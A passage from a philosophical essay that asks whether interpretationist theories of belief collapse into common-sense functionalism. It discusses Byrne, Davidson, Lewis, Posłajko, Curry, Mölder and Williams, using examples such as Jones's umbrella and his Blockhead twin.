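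We can ask the same about Jones and his umbrella. Does the expert ascribe to him the belief that it will rain because he has it, or does he have it because she would ascribe it? If she ascribes it because he has it, she is like a perfect thermometer, which shows the temperature but does not make the day warm. Most people think of belief this way. According to Krzysztof Posłajko, a critic of interpretationism, the view is novel because it reverses this order. Interpretationists start from the practice of ascribing beliefs and hold that people have beliefs because of it.

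Byrne adopts a more exact approach to the question, developed by Mark Johnston and Crispin Wright. They compare the things that fall under a concept with the things our best judges would say fall under it. These may match just because the judges are lucky or skilful. If we can know without observation that they match, the concept is judgement-dependent.

Byrne illustrates this with moral goodness. Many people find it odd to think that we might never be able to discover some moral facts, so they might accept that a state of affairs is morally good if and only if an Impartial Observer, an idealised impartial human being, would be disposed to judge it good. If we base the Observer on humans as they actually are, the moral facts would have been the same even if we had all made different moral judgements.

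The account of belief that Byrne tests has the same form, with the expert in place of the Observer. Byrne resists the inference that Jones has his belief because the expert would ascribe it. Wright might seem to support that inference, since he calls the verdicts of such judges "extension-determining", meaning that they determine what falls under the concept. But "if and only if" works in both directions, and Byrne sees no obvious reason to treat one side as more basic. He adds a reason that applies only to belief. The expert's verdict is itself a belief, so the account presupposes facts about what someone believes, or would believe under ideal conditions. If her verdict made Jones a believer, we would have to ask what made her one, and appealing to a further expert would raise the same question.

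Interpretationists who claim only that Jones's beliefs match the expert's verdicts can accept premise 6, because they have said nothing about what makes him a believer. They could even be common-sense functionalists who think a perfect judge would never miss a belief. To hold a distinct view, they must claim that believing consists partly in what the expert would say.

Johnston raises a difficulty for claims of this kind, which he calls the problem of the missing explanation. It seems informative to say that an interpreter ascribes a belief to Jones because he has it. But if having the belief just is being such that she would ascribe it, we learn only that she ascribes it because he is such that she would. The argument is strongest for ordinary interpreters. When a neighbour correctly says that Jones expects rain, adding "because he does" rules out a lucky guess. The expert never guesses,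 so interpretationists can say that no further explanation is missing in her case.

### How the expert becomes redundant

Byrne does not count a theory as interpretationist if the expert could be removed from it. He imagines a theory on which believing that snow is white is being disposed to produce the words "snow is white", and every other belief has a similar equivalent. Its defenders could make it sound interpretationist by inventing an expert who knows the subject's dispositions and the list of equivalences, but she would only be applying the list, which anyone could do. For the same reason, he says that reducing beliefs to inner facts makes the interpreter redundant.

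Critics who charge interpretationism with collapse apply this point to causal roles. Let *B* be the claim that Jones believes it will rain, *V* the claim that the expert would say that he does, and *R* the claim that Jones is in a state with the causal role that common sense gives to that belief, as spelled out by Lewis's method.

1. *B* if and only if *V*, according to interpretationists.
2. *V* if and only if *R*, provided that the expert looks inside Jones and applies everyday principles about what thoughts cause.
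3. Therefore, *B* if and only if *R*.

The conclusion does not mention the expert, but this is not yet a reason to remove her, because the same reasoning works in reverse. A functionalist who accepts the second and third lines must also accept the first, which does not mention causal roles.

Two theories can agree about every case and still be different theories. Necessarily, a triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles. Yet, as *Instrumentalism and Interpretationism* points out, someone can believe that a triangle has equal sides without working out that its angles are equal. Similarly, Euthyphro's definition was faulty even though it may have picked out exactly the right acts.

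The expert attributes to Jones the belief that it will rain because she has found states in him that cause one another in the right ways. Nothing she would say explains why they do. This gives the functionalist an advantage, because if the states' causal roles explain her verdict and can also explain the belief, the theory does not need her verdict to explain it.

Interpretationists can reply that the functional role explains the belief only by way of the expert's verdict. Suppose a judge names the player of the match after a game of cricket. The runs and wickets explain her choice, and someone who knew her well enough could have predicted it, but the winner is player of the match only because she chose him. The highest scorer, by contrast, has that status because of the runs he made, even if an announcer always names the right player.

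Interpretationists can use Byrne's observation that the expert would not interpret two people differently unless they or their surroundings differed physically. (If two interpretations fit someone equally well, she would say that his beliefs were indeterminate, and she would say the same of his physical double.) Interpretationism would therefore explain why people cannot differ in belief without some physical difference. It would do so without reducing beliefs to physical facts, because the expert, who is a believer herself, remains part of the explanation.

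Physical facts, including internal ones, can determine every verdict the expert reaches without making her redundant. Interpretationists think she is indispensable because no set of rules could replace her judgement of what is rational.

### Rationality without a rule book

To make his argument in *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson compares ascribing beliefs to measuring lengths. Nobody could measure lengths without assuming that if rod A is longer than rod B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. If our results broke this rule, we would conclude that a rod had shrunk or that we had measured badly. He thinks we must similarly assume that people are largely rational in order to ascribe beliefs to them. An interpreter who could find almost no sense in the beliefs she was ascribing would conclude that she had misunderstood her subject. Physicists do not have to assume that the things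 they describe are rational.

Suppose a scientist has always found a pattern of brain activity, N, in people who believe it will rain. Then N occurs in a woman who hangs out her washing, plans a picnic and says the day will be fine. An interpreter looks for the beliefs that make the best overall sense of the woman, and so will not ascribe the belief about rain merely because N has occurred. Davidson concludes that no strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions, can connect physical states with beliefs. He still holds that every mental event is a physical event and that people cannot differ mentally without differing physically.

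The course notes offer a shorter argument. If the physical facts settled which mental states people have, they would also settle what counts as rational, which they cannot do. This conclusion goes further than Davidson, who denies that strict laws lead from physical facts to beliefs but does not claim that the physical facts leave open what people believe.

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argues that nobody could write down as rules everything a kind person knows about how to treat people. However careful the rules were, cases would eventually arise in which following them mechanically would seem wrong even to their author. In *Functionalism and Anomalous Monism* (1985), he uses the same idea against functionalists. When we explain what Jones did by his beliefs and desires, we show that it was at least roughly what he *ought* to have done given them. Functionalists who describe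 a causal role say only what a state *tends* to bring about. McDowell thinks no list of tendencies can capture the ideal of rationality these explanations rely on.

According to one platitude in the toy theory of Jones's beliefs, the belief that it will rain tends to cause the belief that there will be no cricket. But it should not do so if Jones has heard that the ground has a new roof, unless he distrusts the person who told him, unless that person has just shown him a photograph, and so on. Logic does not settle what he should think either. If he believes that rain stops cricket, that it will rain and that there will be cricket, he can infer that at least one of these is false, but not which one to give up. A good interpreter can usually see which it would be sensible to give up. Someone who tried to put this skill into the platitudes would have to mention more beliefs with each exception,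 and those beliefs would need exceptions of their own.

One belief can also lead people to do opposite things. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko borrows an example from Wright. Someone who believes the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in joyfully because he likes cold water or wants to show how tough he is.

Lewis has a good answer to some of this. He requires only that most of the platitudes be true, so a rough list of tendencies might be enough to pick out one state in Jones, without anyone specifying what it would be rational to think in every case. The answer works best if one state fits the list much better than any other. It is less convincing for fine distinctions, such as whether Jones believes that it will rain or merely thinks rain likely enough to justify carrying an umbrella. Interpreters draw such distinctions by considering how everything else Jones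 thinks and does fits together.

It is also doubtful that interpreters all aim at a single ideal of rationality. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, draws on recent work by philosophers and psychologists to argue that people follow many norms when they ascribe beliefs. He concludes that interpretationists must either stop treating belief as normative by nature or accept that different norms help constitute it in different contexts. This variety of norms would make the rules even harder to write down. But interpretationists would also have to say which norms their expert follows, and it would be less obvious that there is just one expert whose verdicts count.

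### What an interpreter's ability responds to

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reject uncodifiability. Under the heading "Abilities are not Miracles", *Instrumentalism and Interpretationism* argues that if people can tell what is rational, this ability must have a physical explanation, even though nobody yet knows what it is. Rationality therefore cannot be uncodifiable in principle.

When an interpreter decides that both Jones and a stranger with quite different habits believe that it will rain, her brain must be responding to something about each of them. A complete theory of her brain would identify what she responds to, so we could use the theory instead of her. Functionalists can add that people learn the word "believes" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones, which would be very surprising if the examples had nothing in common.

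Taken literally, the claim of uncodifiability seems to be false. Blockhead's programmers could in principle add the expert's verdict to each entry in their table of Jones's possible lives, and if she also needed facts about his insides, they could list those as finely as she could distinguish them. The table would then be a finite set of rules that covered every case. Interpretationists should therefore make the weaker claim that no rules explain *why* all the entries marked "believes that it will rain" belong together. The table certainly would not explain this, since its makers would have had to consult the expert about every entry.

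A theory of a real interpreter's brain would also predict her mistakes. The expert makes none, so we would have to find the mistakes and remove them. But a neuroscientist can explain why an interpreter hesitated without knowing whether she was right to. Functionalists could say that her mistakes are the verdicts she would withdraw with more time and evidence. But people sometimes change their minds for the worse, so someone would have to judge which changes were improvements.

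Even a perfect theory of the expert might describe her ability without removing the need to mention her. Suppose that neuroscientists learn to predict from the wording of a joke exactly how much an audience will laugh. The audience's sense of humour would then not be mysterious, but if funny jokes had nothing in common except that they made such people laugh, we would still have to mention the audience to say what being funny is. Similarly, interpreters may respond to many different causal patterns that have nothing in common except how interpreters respond to them.

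Whether such a collection of patterns would be a functional role depends partly on how strictly we use the term. Each pattern is a way in which states cause one another and lead to behaviour, so functionalists could join them all with "or" and call the result the role of believing that it will rain. The patterns need not share anything else. Posłajko points out that being a valve is a functional property, although valves have nothing substantial in common beyond what makes them valves. Predators, by contrast, seem to share many features besides hunting.

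But we can say what a valve does without listing every valve. If only an interpreter could tell whether a new pattern belonged in the collection, functionalists could not say what the patterns do except by listing them or mentioning her. Common-sense functionalists would then struggle to explain what they mean by saying that the role is implicit in everyday understanding. They usually compare this understanding to knowledge of grammar, whose rules linguists can at least try to write down. If nobody could even in principle write down a theory of belief, "implicit theory" would be little more than another name for the interpreter's ability.

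The argument from abilities therefore shows that interpreters respond to something physical, but not that anyone could describe it without mentioning interpreters. Interpretationists have not shown that such a description is impossible. They can point out that every list so far has failed, but speakers followed the rules of grammar for thousands of years before anyone stated them.

Tad Zawidzki's defence of Dennett, discussed in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, falls between the two sides. On his view, the patterns that count as believing are those that a certain naturally occurring kind of system detects. Developmental psychologists study such systems, which include human beings. When one such system interprets another, its own behaviour has a pattern that further interpreters can detect. Zawidzki thinks this removes the threat of circularity. His account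 involves only behavioural patterns and dispositions, although we cannot pick out the right ones without mentioning interpreters.

The paper concludes that interpreters matter to our method of studying thought but not to the metaphysics of thought. If so, premise 6 is true, because an interpreter's verdict is not part of what makes someone a believer. But it would no longer follow that interpretationism is a form of common-sense functionalism, since functionalists could not give their definition of belief.

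### How interpretation could make a belief

Most interpretationists want to make more than a point about method, so they have to explain how interpretation could help to make someone a believer. Posłajko has debated this with Curry and Bruno Mölder, who defend different versions of interpretationism. Posłajko starts from a dilemma. If ordinary people's verdicts determine what Jones believes, ordinary people can never be wrong about him. If an ideal judge's verdicts determine it, the theory has little to do with how people actually interpret each other.

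Curry avoids the dilemma by giving up the ideal judge and making belief depend on models instead of judgements. A model is an interpreter's conception of what someone with a certain belief is like, and to have the belief is to fit the model well enough. For example, George wants to impress his new boss, Nadia, so he refuses meat in front of her and condemns factory farming. She concludes that he thinks eating meat is wrong. But in her model, someone with that belief avoids burgers even when nobody is looking. George does not, so she is mistaken by the standard of her own model. George can have or lack the belief without anyone judging him, but according to Curry, an actual interpreter must have a model of that belief.

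In a 2023 reply, Posłajko grants that this leaves room for mistakes but denies that it explains how a model could constitute a belief. A theory of how people ascribe beliefs is compatible with very different theories of what beliefs are. A follower of Fodor, who thinks beliefs are sentences stored in the head, could agree that we use models to find out what people believe. A fictionalist could agree that we use models but deny that there are any beliefs.

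Curry also thinks that what someone believes can be relative to a model. He imagines a priest and a deacon who know the same facts about a parishioner but disagree about whether she believes that Jesus rose from the dead, because they have different conceptions of that belief. Curry holds that both may be right. Posłajko replies that a truth can be relative without depending on anyone's mind. On John MacFarlane's view, for example, the future branches, so the truth of some statements about time is relative to the context from which we assess them, but our assessing them does not create the facts about the future. Curry's relativism is also a problem for interpretationists who want an expert, since no one's verdict would settle the dispute between the priest and the deacon.

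In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Curry (2023) answers that beliefs could not exist if no interpreters had models of them. He compares being a believer to being nutritious. A peach would contain the same chemicals if nothing had a digestive system, but there would be no reason to call some of them nutrients. Similarly, people would have the same dispositions if there were no interpreters, but nothing would unite some of those dispositions into a belief. He quotes Dennett's remark that such patterns are objective but "made to order for our narcissistic concerns".

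This seems to get the history of our species wrong, since early humans presumably needed beliefs before they could learn to interpret one another. Curry replies that when we imagine early humans with beliefs, we are applying our own models to them. He thinks that if we set those models aside, we can just as easily imagine that early humans had only dispositions, which became beliefs once people began to interpret one another.

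Davidson once held that meaning similarly depends on actual interpreters. As Byrne reports, he argued in 1992 that a child's word "table" refers to tables only if a second person reacts both to the child and to the same tables. Without the second person's reactions, nothing would determine whether the child was responding to the table or to something on its own skin. Byrne objects that if nobody ever heard him say "chair", there would be no answer to what he meant by it. Davidson cannot reply that an interpreter *would* have understood Byrne, because the argument is meant to show that possible interpreters are not enough.

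Curry's comparison with nutrients is also open to question. Posłajko accepts that nothing could be nutritious if no organism could take in nourishment, because this seems to be part of the concept of being nutritious. But it is far from obvious that the concept of belief involves interpreters in the same way, and many people assume that beliefs are simply in our heads.

In *Belief*, Mölder keeps a general standard for ascriptions but makes it easier to meet than an ideal expert's. On his view, people have the beliefs that are canonically ascribable to them. An ascription is canonical if it fits together information about the person's behaviour, stimulation, background and other mental states, and would need no revision if someone actually made it. Ordinary people can in principle make such ascriptions, but nobody has to make one for the person to have the belief.

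Mölder adds that beliefs are "pleonastic" properties, meaning that having one is just fitting a certain description. Posłajko objects that we could say the same of boulders. A boulder is just a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across, but nobody thinks that interpretation makes a rock a boulder. Mölder replies that once we have fixed what "boulder" means, the empirical facts settle whether the word applies. Even after we fix what "belief" means, someone still has to find the most coherent way to combine the evidence about each person. He concludes that we cannot eliminate the interpreter, because no one can codify the competence this takes.

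Posłajko asks whether this difference concerns how we find things out or what makes them the case. If Mölder means only that beliefs are harder to identify than boulders, many philosophers who are not interpretationists can agree. If he means that interpretation helps to make someone a believer, Posłajko does not see how Mölder's "lightweight" kind of constitution explains this.

Mölder's reply depends on uncodifiability, the claim that no one could write down the rules for combining the evidence. He states this claim but doesn't argue for it. If the rules could be written down, finding out what Jones believes would be like taking a complicated measurement. Even if they couldn't, Mölder's opponents might say that Jones's dispositions already make one ascription the most coherent, whether or not there is anyone to work it out.

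### Whether dispositions would be enough

Posłajko recommends leaving interpretation out of the theory of belief. On a plain dispositional theory, to believe that it will rain is to have the right dispositions to act, think and feel. Its defenders can agree with interpretationists that we can ascribe beliefs to people without knowing how they work inside, and that there is sometimes no fact about whether someone believes something. He admits that dispositionalists still have to explain why people with the same belief can behave so differently, but considers this easier than explaining how interpretation constitutes belief.

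Curry thinks that plain dispositionalism cannot do without interpreters, because its defenders have to say which dispositions are relevant to a given belief. A person who avoids the cold sea and one who plunges in can both believe that it is cold, yet share few obvious dispositions. If a dispositionalist says that the relevant dispositions all come from one kind of inner state, she might as well identify the belief with that state, and her theory collapses into scientific functionalism. If she says that they are the ones people associate with the belief, her theory depends on interpreters again. Curry thinks that this is already true of Eric Schwitzgebel's theory, which Posłajko cites as plain dispositionalism, because Schwitzgebel defines believing as matching a "dispositional stereotype", which usually comes from everyday psychology.

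Curry directs the same argument at Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's version of common-sense functionalism, reversing the charge of collapse. If common-sense functionalists need everyday understanding to identify which dispositions or roles matter, perhaps their theory depends on interpreters.

They can answer that using everyday understanding to define a role is different from making it part of the role. Geologists chose 25.6 centimetres as the lower limit for boulders, but plenty of rocks were larger than that before there were geologists. Lewis likewise uses platitudes to say which causal role he means. Anyone in a state with that role then has the belief, even in a world where nobody has thought of the platitudes. Byrne's interpretationist can say the same about that world, because the expert does not have to exist. Curry has to say that people there have beliefs only relative to our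 models. His view is clearly distinct from functionalism, but only because he makes belief depend on actual interpreters, which many people will find hard to accept.

In his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Posłajko argues that beliefs exist but are not real. In his view, they exist because people often ascribe them truly, but they are not real because, as far as we know, people who share a belief have too little else in common to form a natural kind, the sort of group about which scientists can make surprising generalisations. A 2025 issue of *Studia Semiotyczne* about the book, also titled *Unreal Beliefs*, includes papers by Curry and Mölder.

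Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, replies that Posłajko is looking for the similarity in the wrong place. When Alicja says that her friends Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup, the similarity is that both friends fit her model of that belief. If she is right about them, she can better predict how they will bet. Curry compares beliefs to poisons, which have no chemistry in common but have similar effects on living things. Posłajko answers that beliefs support few predictions, because people's actions also depend on their desires and other beliefs.

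The comparison with poison may help functionalists more than Curry intends. Being poisonous is a causal role, and we can describe it as long as we mention the organisms that poisons harm. Curry says that a pattern of dispositions is a belief because of the functional role it plays in the social lives of interpreters, not because of a role inside the believer. If he is right, a pattern that only interpreters can pick out may still be a functional role, but one that includes the interpreters. Common-sense functionalists could accept such a role only if everyday platitudes about belief mentioned its effects on interpreters, and most of the familiar ones are about what beliefs do to the person who has them.

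A plain dispositional theory does no better than interpretationism with Jones's Blockhead twin. Posłajko wants to be able to deny that some convincing robots have beliefs, and suggests that their dispositions may not be rich enough. His example is a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner that can answer questions and steer itself but has no plans or motives. But the twin's behaviour is exactly as rich as Jones's, and an interpreter would find the same plans and motives in it. Dispositions to think and feel might distinguish the two, but we cannot tell whether the twin has those without first deciding whether it thinks. Mölder's canonical ascriptions rely on similar outward evidence, so on his theory too the twin would have Jones's belief about the rain, unless Mölder added a condition on its internal processes.

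## Accounts that divide the work between role and interpretation

The charge of collapse rests on treating interpretationism and common-sense functionalism as rival answers to one question, namely what makes it true that Jones believes it will rain. That question has two parts: what makes his state a belief rather than a hope, and what makes it about rain rather than cricket. Jones could hope that it will rain without believing that it will, which would be a different attitude with the same content. He could also believe that the cricket starts at two, which would be the same attitude with a different content. Perhaps functionalists can explain the attitude and interpretationists the content.

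Philosophers who take beliefs to be inner representations often divide the work this way. *Dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) describes a parent who believes that her daughter is at school. She keeps a representation with that content in memory, ready for use if someone asks where her daughter is. Being stored and ready for use makes the representation a belief, but something else has to explain why it is about her daughter. As Pautz describes Fodor's version, someone believes that *p* if an inner sentence in their "belief-box" means that *p*. Fodor then explains meaning by causes, so he needs no interpreter for either part. Roughly, an inner word means *horse* if horses cause it and anything else that causes it, such as a cow on a dark night, does so only because horses do.

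The toy theory of Jones's beliefs had platitudes about the belief that it will rain, taken as a single item, without separating attitude from content. Not every belief can be defined this way, because people can believe indefinitely many things and nobody knows a separate platitude for each. Functionalists therefore need general principles connecting contents with causes and effects, and interpretationists have been working on such principles for decades.

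### Williams's two-part definition

Williams keeps Fodor's two parts but explains content by interpretation. In his definition, someone has a core belief that *p* if and only if they are in an inner state *s* such that:

1. *s* plays the belief role, and
2. the most rationalising interpretation assigns to *s* the content that *p*.

He originally required a separate state for each belief as well, but has withdrawn that condition.

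In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, a short summary of his book of the same name, Williams (2021) explains that interpretation starts from perceptions and intentions that already have content. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, and it represents the temperature because its function is to respond to temperature. Williams thinks that perceptions represent things in roughly the same way, and that intentions represent the movements they have the function of producing. He doubts that this works for beliefs and desires. Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but it falls down. Harry wants world peace and doesn't get it. Nothing has malfunctioned in either of them, so we cannot infer what Sally believes from what caused her belief, or what Harry wants from what his desire brings about.

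Jones sees dark clouds and forms the intention to pick up his umbrella. Suppose two inner states come between the perception and the intention. *s*₁ appears when he sees dark clouds and goes away when the sky clears, while *s*₂ persists whatever the weather. He forms the intention only when he has both. If these roles are enough to make *s*₁ a belief and *s*₂ a desire, we still have to find their contents, and more than one assignment of contents fits what he does.

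| | Content of the belief *s*₁ | Content of the desire *s*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible assignment | Water is about to fall from the sky | No water falls on me |
| Perverse assignment | Mud is about to fall from the sky | No mud falls on me |

An umbrella keeps off both water and mud, so on either assignment Jones's action makes sense given his beliefs and desires. The example follows one of Pautz's, in which Sally picks a tomato and a perverse interpreter says that she wants to eat a chunk of mud. Williams rejects such assignments by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Structural rationality includes taking suitable means to one's ends, and Jones has it on both assignments. Substantive rationality includes responding properly to reasons. Ordinary dark clouds are a reason to expect water but not mud, so the sensible assignment makes Jones more rational overall.

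The causes and effects of *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the same whichever assignment we choose. So a functionalist who says only what role beliefs play in general has not told us what Jones believes.

Some perverse assignments are harder to reject. In an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Williams describes interpretations on which someone believes that the universe is empty except for a "bubble" containing everything they can perceive or affect. Jones would still take his umbrella if he believed this, since the rain would fall inside the bubble. To exclude this interpretation, Williams needs a principle on which clouds and wet streets are poor evidence that the universe is empty outside the bubble.

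Williams also has to choose between rationality and truth. Suppose the clouds are going to blow over. If we say Jones believes it will stay dry, we give him a true belief, which fits Davidson's view that interpreters should find people largely right. But Jones would have no good reason for this belief, and Williams, like Lewis, sees no gain in ascribing true but unjustified beliefs. He defends this by asking why people ascribe beliefs. If someone is rational, we can offer them reasons and trust them to respond, which makes it possible to inquire and act together.

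In Williams's definition, an interpretation is just an assignment of contents to states, and no expert or anyone else has to make it. His theory is therefore not interpretationism by Byrne's standard. It isn't plain common-sense functionalism either, because Williams starts from physical facts and adds facts about when beliefs and actions are justified. According to Pautz, Williams allows that physical facts may ground these normative facts even if nobody can define them in physical terms. His theory thus combines a causal role with a standard of rationality that he does not reduce to causal roles.

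### Whether the two parts come apart

On this division of labour, Jones's Blockhead twin should fail the role requirement, because if nothing in the twin plays the belief role, it has no beliefs to interpret. An interpretationist who adopted Williams's definition could then accept the functionalist's reason for rejecting the twin but deny premise 6 of the dilemma, on the grounds that knowing which of Jones's states are beliefs does not tell us what he believes.

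As Pautz notes, Williams gives no general functional account of the belief role, that is, of what puts an inner sentence in someone's belief-box. The part of the definition that has to exclude Blockhead is therefore the less developed one. In reply, Williams suggests that accepting a public sentence could be a functional state, defined by its causal and inferential relations to other accepted sentences and to inner attitudes. Anything that plays this role would count, whether or not it is inside the head. If Jones has written "rain on Saturday" in his diary and uses the entry as he would use a memory, the entry might qualify.

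But whether one state leads to another by inference depends on what the states are about. If Jones believes that it will rain, he can infer that there will be no cricket. A state about the price of fish would not follow from that belief, even if the belief reliably caused it. So we cannot check that a state has the right inferential relations without some idea of its content. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's objection to Blockhead also relies on content, because they require later thoughts to depend on the content of earlier ones. Functionalists therefore probably can't finish describing the belief role before interpreting the states. They would have to try out attitudes and contents together until the causes and effects made sense, as interpreters already do.

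The interpretation part also has gaps. Pautz asks what makes Sally's inner word for addition mean addition, rather than an operation that gives the same results except for a few numbers too large for her to calculate with. Everything she is disposed to do fits both meanings. Williams would define numbers and addition from the logical idea of matching the members of two groups one to one, which might work for arithmetic. But Pautz also doubts that rationality explains how a word like "game" gets its meaning, and it is hard to see what could serve as the starting point there.

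Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, raise a more general problem against Lewis and Pautz as well as Williams. Epistemologists disagree about whether a body of evidence can permit several rational responses or only one, and Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that the theory faces a problem either way. Suppose that evidence is permissive, that Jones could reasonably respond to the clouds by expecting rain or by suspending judgement, and that he would carry his umbrella in either case. Interpreting him so as to make him as rational as possible would then not settle whether he expects rain or suspends judgement.

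### Lewis's combined view

Lewis also combined causal roles with principles of rationality, but he did not treat interpretation as separate from causal role. For him, a mental state is whatever fills the role that common sense gives it, and common sense includes the principles of charity and rationalisation that his imaginary knower applies to Karl. These principles are also platitudes, though more general than the one about clouds and rain.

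On the combined view, an assignment gives each of Jones's relevant inner states an attitude and a content. It fits him well if, supposing it is correct, his beliefs respond reasonably to his evidence and his actions serve his desires given his beliefs. Jones believes that *p* if and only if the best-fitting assignment counts a state he is in as the belief that *p*. The mud assignment fits badly because it gives him a belief that his evidence does not support. The view still defines belief by causal role, since it requires Jones's states to come from his surroundings and lead to his actions in a certain pattern. But a few principles now cover any number of beliefs.

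Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, groups Lewis with Davidson because both assign people the states that best rationalise what they do. Byrne uses "interpretationist" more narrowly and denies that Lewis is one. In Byrne's sense, Lewis is a functionalist who includes the interpreter's methods in the definition of belief but does not think her verdict helps to make anyone a believer.

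Including interpretation in an account does not by itself exclude Blockhead. As Pautz notes, Lewis and Robert Stalnaker allowed us to assign many beliefs to a whole person at a given moment. Such an assignment, if it fits Jones, will also fit his twin unless the principles of interpretation require thoughts to produce one another.

An interpretationist might accept losing the expert if the rest of her view survived. Davidson most wanted to keep the idea that belief is subject to an ideal of rationality. Whether that idea survives depends on what a functionalist does with the word "reasonably" in the definition. If she replaces it with a list of what tends to cause what, she needs the rules of rationality that McDowell thought nobody could write down. If she leaves it in, her functionalism already contains much of what Davidson cared about, and interpretationists lose less in the collapse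 than they seem to.

A further question is why these principles, rather than others, should define belief. In the Imperfect Cognitions interview, Williams imagines people who measure in metres without mentioning a unit. They say a table's length is 2, while their neighbours, who use feet, give a different number. Both systems work, but neither number has a special connection with the table. Williams worries that our talk of what beliefs are about might be equally parochial. He defends charity by arguing that, if we dropped it, ascribing beliefs would no longer help us find people we can reason with. A functionalist who only collects platitudes can report that people interpret charitably, but she needs something like Williams's account of the purpose of interpretation to explain why charity matters.

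### What functionalists need from interpreters

Common-sense functionalists also need a theory of how people ascribe beliefs, because they define beliefs by roles that are implicit in that practice. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, quotes Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's claim that these roles are "embodied in our everyday practice of predicting and explaining human behavior". To identify the roles, functionalists have to study the practice, including whether people assume that those they interpret are right or that they are reasonable. The two theories therefore depend on each other, though functionalists can say that they need interpreters only to describe the roles.

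Curry tests this with three people in a café. Mo, the barista, has just poured a French roast at 196°F into a mug made by a local potter. Delia, who ordered it, knows only that it is a dark roast she likes. Her three-year-old son Roger calls every drinking vessel a mug and has a very rough idea of heat. All three believe there is hot coffee in the mug, but they draw different conclusions from that belief and are disposed to do different things. Delia will blow gently on the coffee, and she will sneeze if she puts the mug down next to a vase of daisies. A functionalist has to explain why the blowing, but not the sneezing, has to do with her belief.

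One answer that does not mention interpreters is that a belief has a biological purpose. Kim Sterelny, for example, holds that very different inner states can be the same belief if they serve the same purpose, such as tracking a mouse in the grass. A bat that hears the mouse and an owl that sees it could then share a belief. Curry replies that the beliefs we ascribe to one another have a different purpose, which is to help us make sense of each other.

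### Curry's two kinds of belief

Curry's own solution is to apply the two theories to different things. He distinguishes "attitudes of belief", which people ascribe to each other in daily life, from "cognitive states of belief", which some cognitive scientists posit as working parts of a mind. On his view, interpretationists are right about the attitudes, while functionalists may be right about the cognitive states. In an earlier paper, Curry offers this distinction as a conciliatory gesture to philosophers who want to know how cognitive systems work.

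Curry models belief on colour. Surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour. One surface can also look different colours to different people. About 60 per cent of viewers saw the dress in one photograph as white and gold, and about 30 per cent saw it as blue and black. Curry concludes that the colours we see are not just ways of reflecting light, although a physicist could use the word "colour" for those too. He thinks belief is similar. The people in the café share a belief but not a cognitive state. Conversely, the priest and the deacon ascribe different beliefs to their parishioner, even though they agree about everything she is disposed to do, say and feel.

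The café example does not establish the separation by itself, because a common-sense functionalist can describe the role loosely enough for all three people to fill it. Curry also needs the example of the priest and the deacon, and his opponents can say that one of them is wrong about what the parishioner believes or that the parishioner's belief is vague.

On this distinction, Jones's twin may lack the cognitive states that psychologists would find in Jones but still have the attitude of believing that it will rain, if it fits an interpreter's model of someone with that belief. Cameron and Block could then both be partly right. But Curry's models include dispositions to think and feel, and an interpreter who learned about the table might decide that the twin does neither. Since Curry makes attitudes relative to interpreters, the twin might believe that it will rain relative to Dennett's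 model but not relative to Block's. The truth of premise 3, that the twin has no beliefs, would then depend on the interpreter.

This keeps interpretationism from collapsing into functionalism, but Curry has to accept that cognitive states produce behaviour and that attitudes do not contribute to it directly. So when we say that Jones took his umbrella because he believed it would rain, we are not naming the inner cause of his movement. Curry cites research suggesting that ordinary people don't think of beliefs as inner causes. But if they do, everyday talk of belief already includes the causal claims that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use against Blockhead, and Curry cannot assign those claims to cognitive science alone.

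### Mölder's *Mind Ascribed*

In his book *Mind Ascribed* (2010), Mölder divides the questions differently, separating how a state comes to be about something from what it takes for a person to have a state with that content (Mölder 2017, *Précis of Mind Ascribed*). Williams uses interpretation to explain what beliefs are about, whereas Mölder takes it for granted that words like "rain" have shared meanings and uses interpretation to explain when "believes that it will rain" applies to Jones.

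Mölder (2017), in *Mind Re-ascribed*, compares the difference between being a belief and having one to the difference between being a house and having one. You can know what a house is without knowing the social and legal facts that make one yours. Similarly, he thinks people can know what "belief" means without having any theory of interpretation, even though the beliefs they have are those canonically ascribable to them.

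Mölder does not want to combine his interpretationism with functionalism about the mind. A review of *Mind Ascribed* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises his main objection as a dilemma. If functionalists treat a role as a genuine property distinct from the physical states that fill it, they add something that Mölder's strict physicalism does not allow. If they identify the belief with the physical state, they face the problems of the identity theory. The reviewer answers that biologists and chemists would face the same difficulty, since many different physical arrangements can be a mitochondrion or an exothermic reaction, yet nobody becomes an interpretationist about those. Mölder responds to a similar worry by allowing that some things studied by the special sciences, unlike beliefs, have causal powers of their own. He then has to explain why mitochondria have such powers and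 beliefs do not.

He also resists common-sense functionalism in particular. He agrees that everyday psychology guides us when we ascribe beliefs, but denies that the causal roles it describes fix what mental words mean. He thinks the meaning of such a word is more like a dictionary entry than an encyclopaedia article, since everyone who uses the word must have some grasp of its meaning. Common-sense functionalists would reply that people grasp a great deal implicitly, as they do with grammar.

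Mölder thinks functionalists could add interpretation to their theory. Slors (2015), in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, quotes Mölder's suggestion that having a state with a certain functional role might itself be a matter of interpretation. This would reverse the charge of collapse, because functionalists would need an interpreter to settle which roles a person's states play.

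For Slors, interpretation describes facts that functionalism may explain. If John believes that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, he would say "Amsterdam" if someone asked him and would point to it on a map. An interpreter ascribes the belief because facts like these are useful for prediction. If functionalists are right, these facts hold because John has a state with the appropriate causal role. But Slors requires only that something explain them, and he would accept a purely neural explanation instead. Mölder objects that the account then rests mainly on what John would do, and that interpretability is useful but dispensable. The objection seems right. Slors's interpretationism does not collapse into functionalism, but it has largely merged with a dispositional theory. He would also have little reason to reject Jones's twin as a believer, since its table explains very well what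 it would do.

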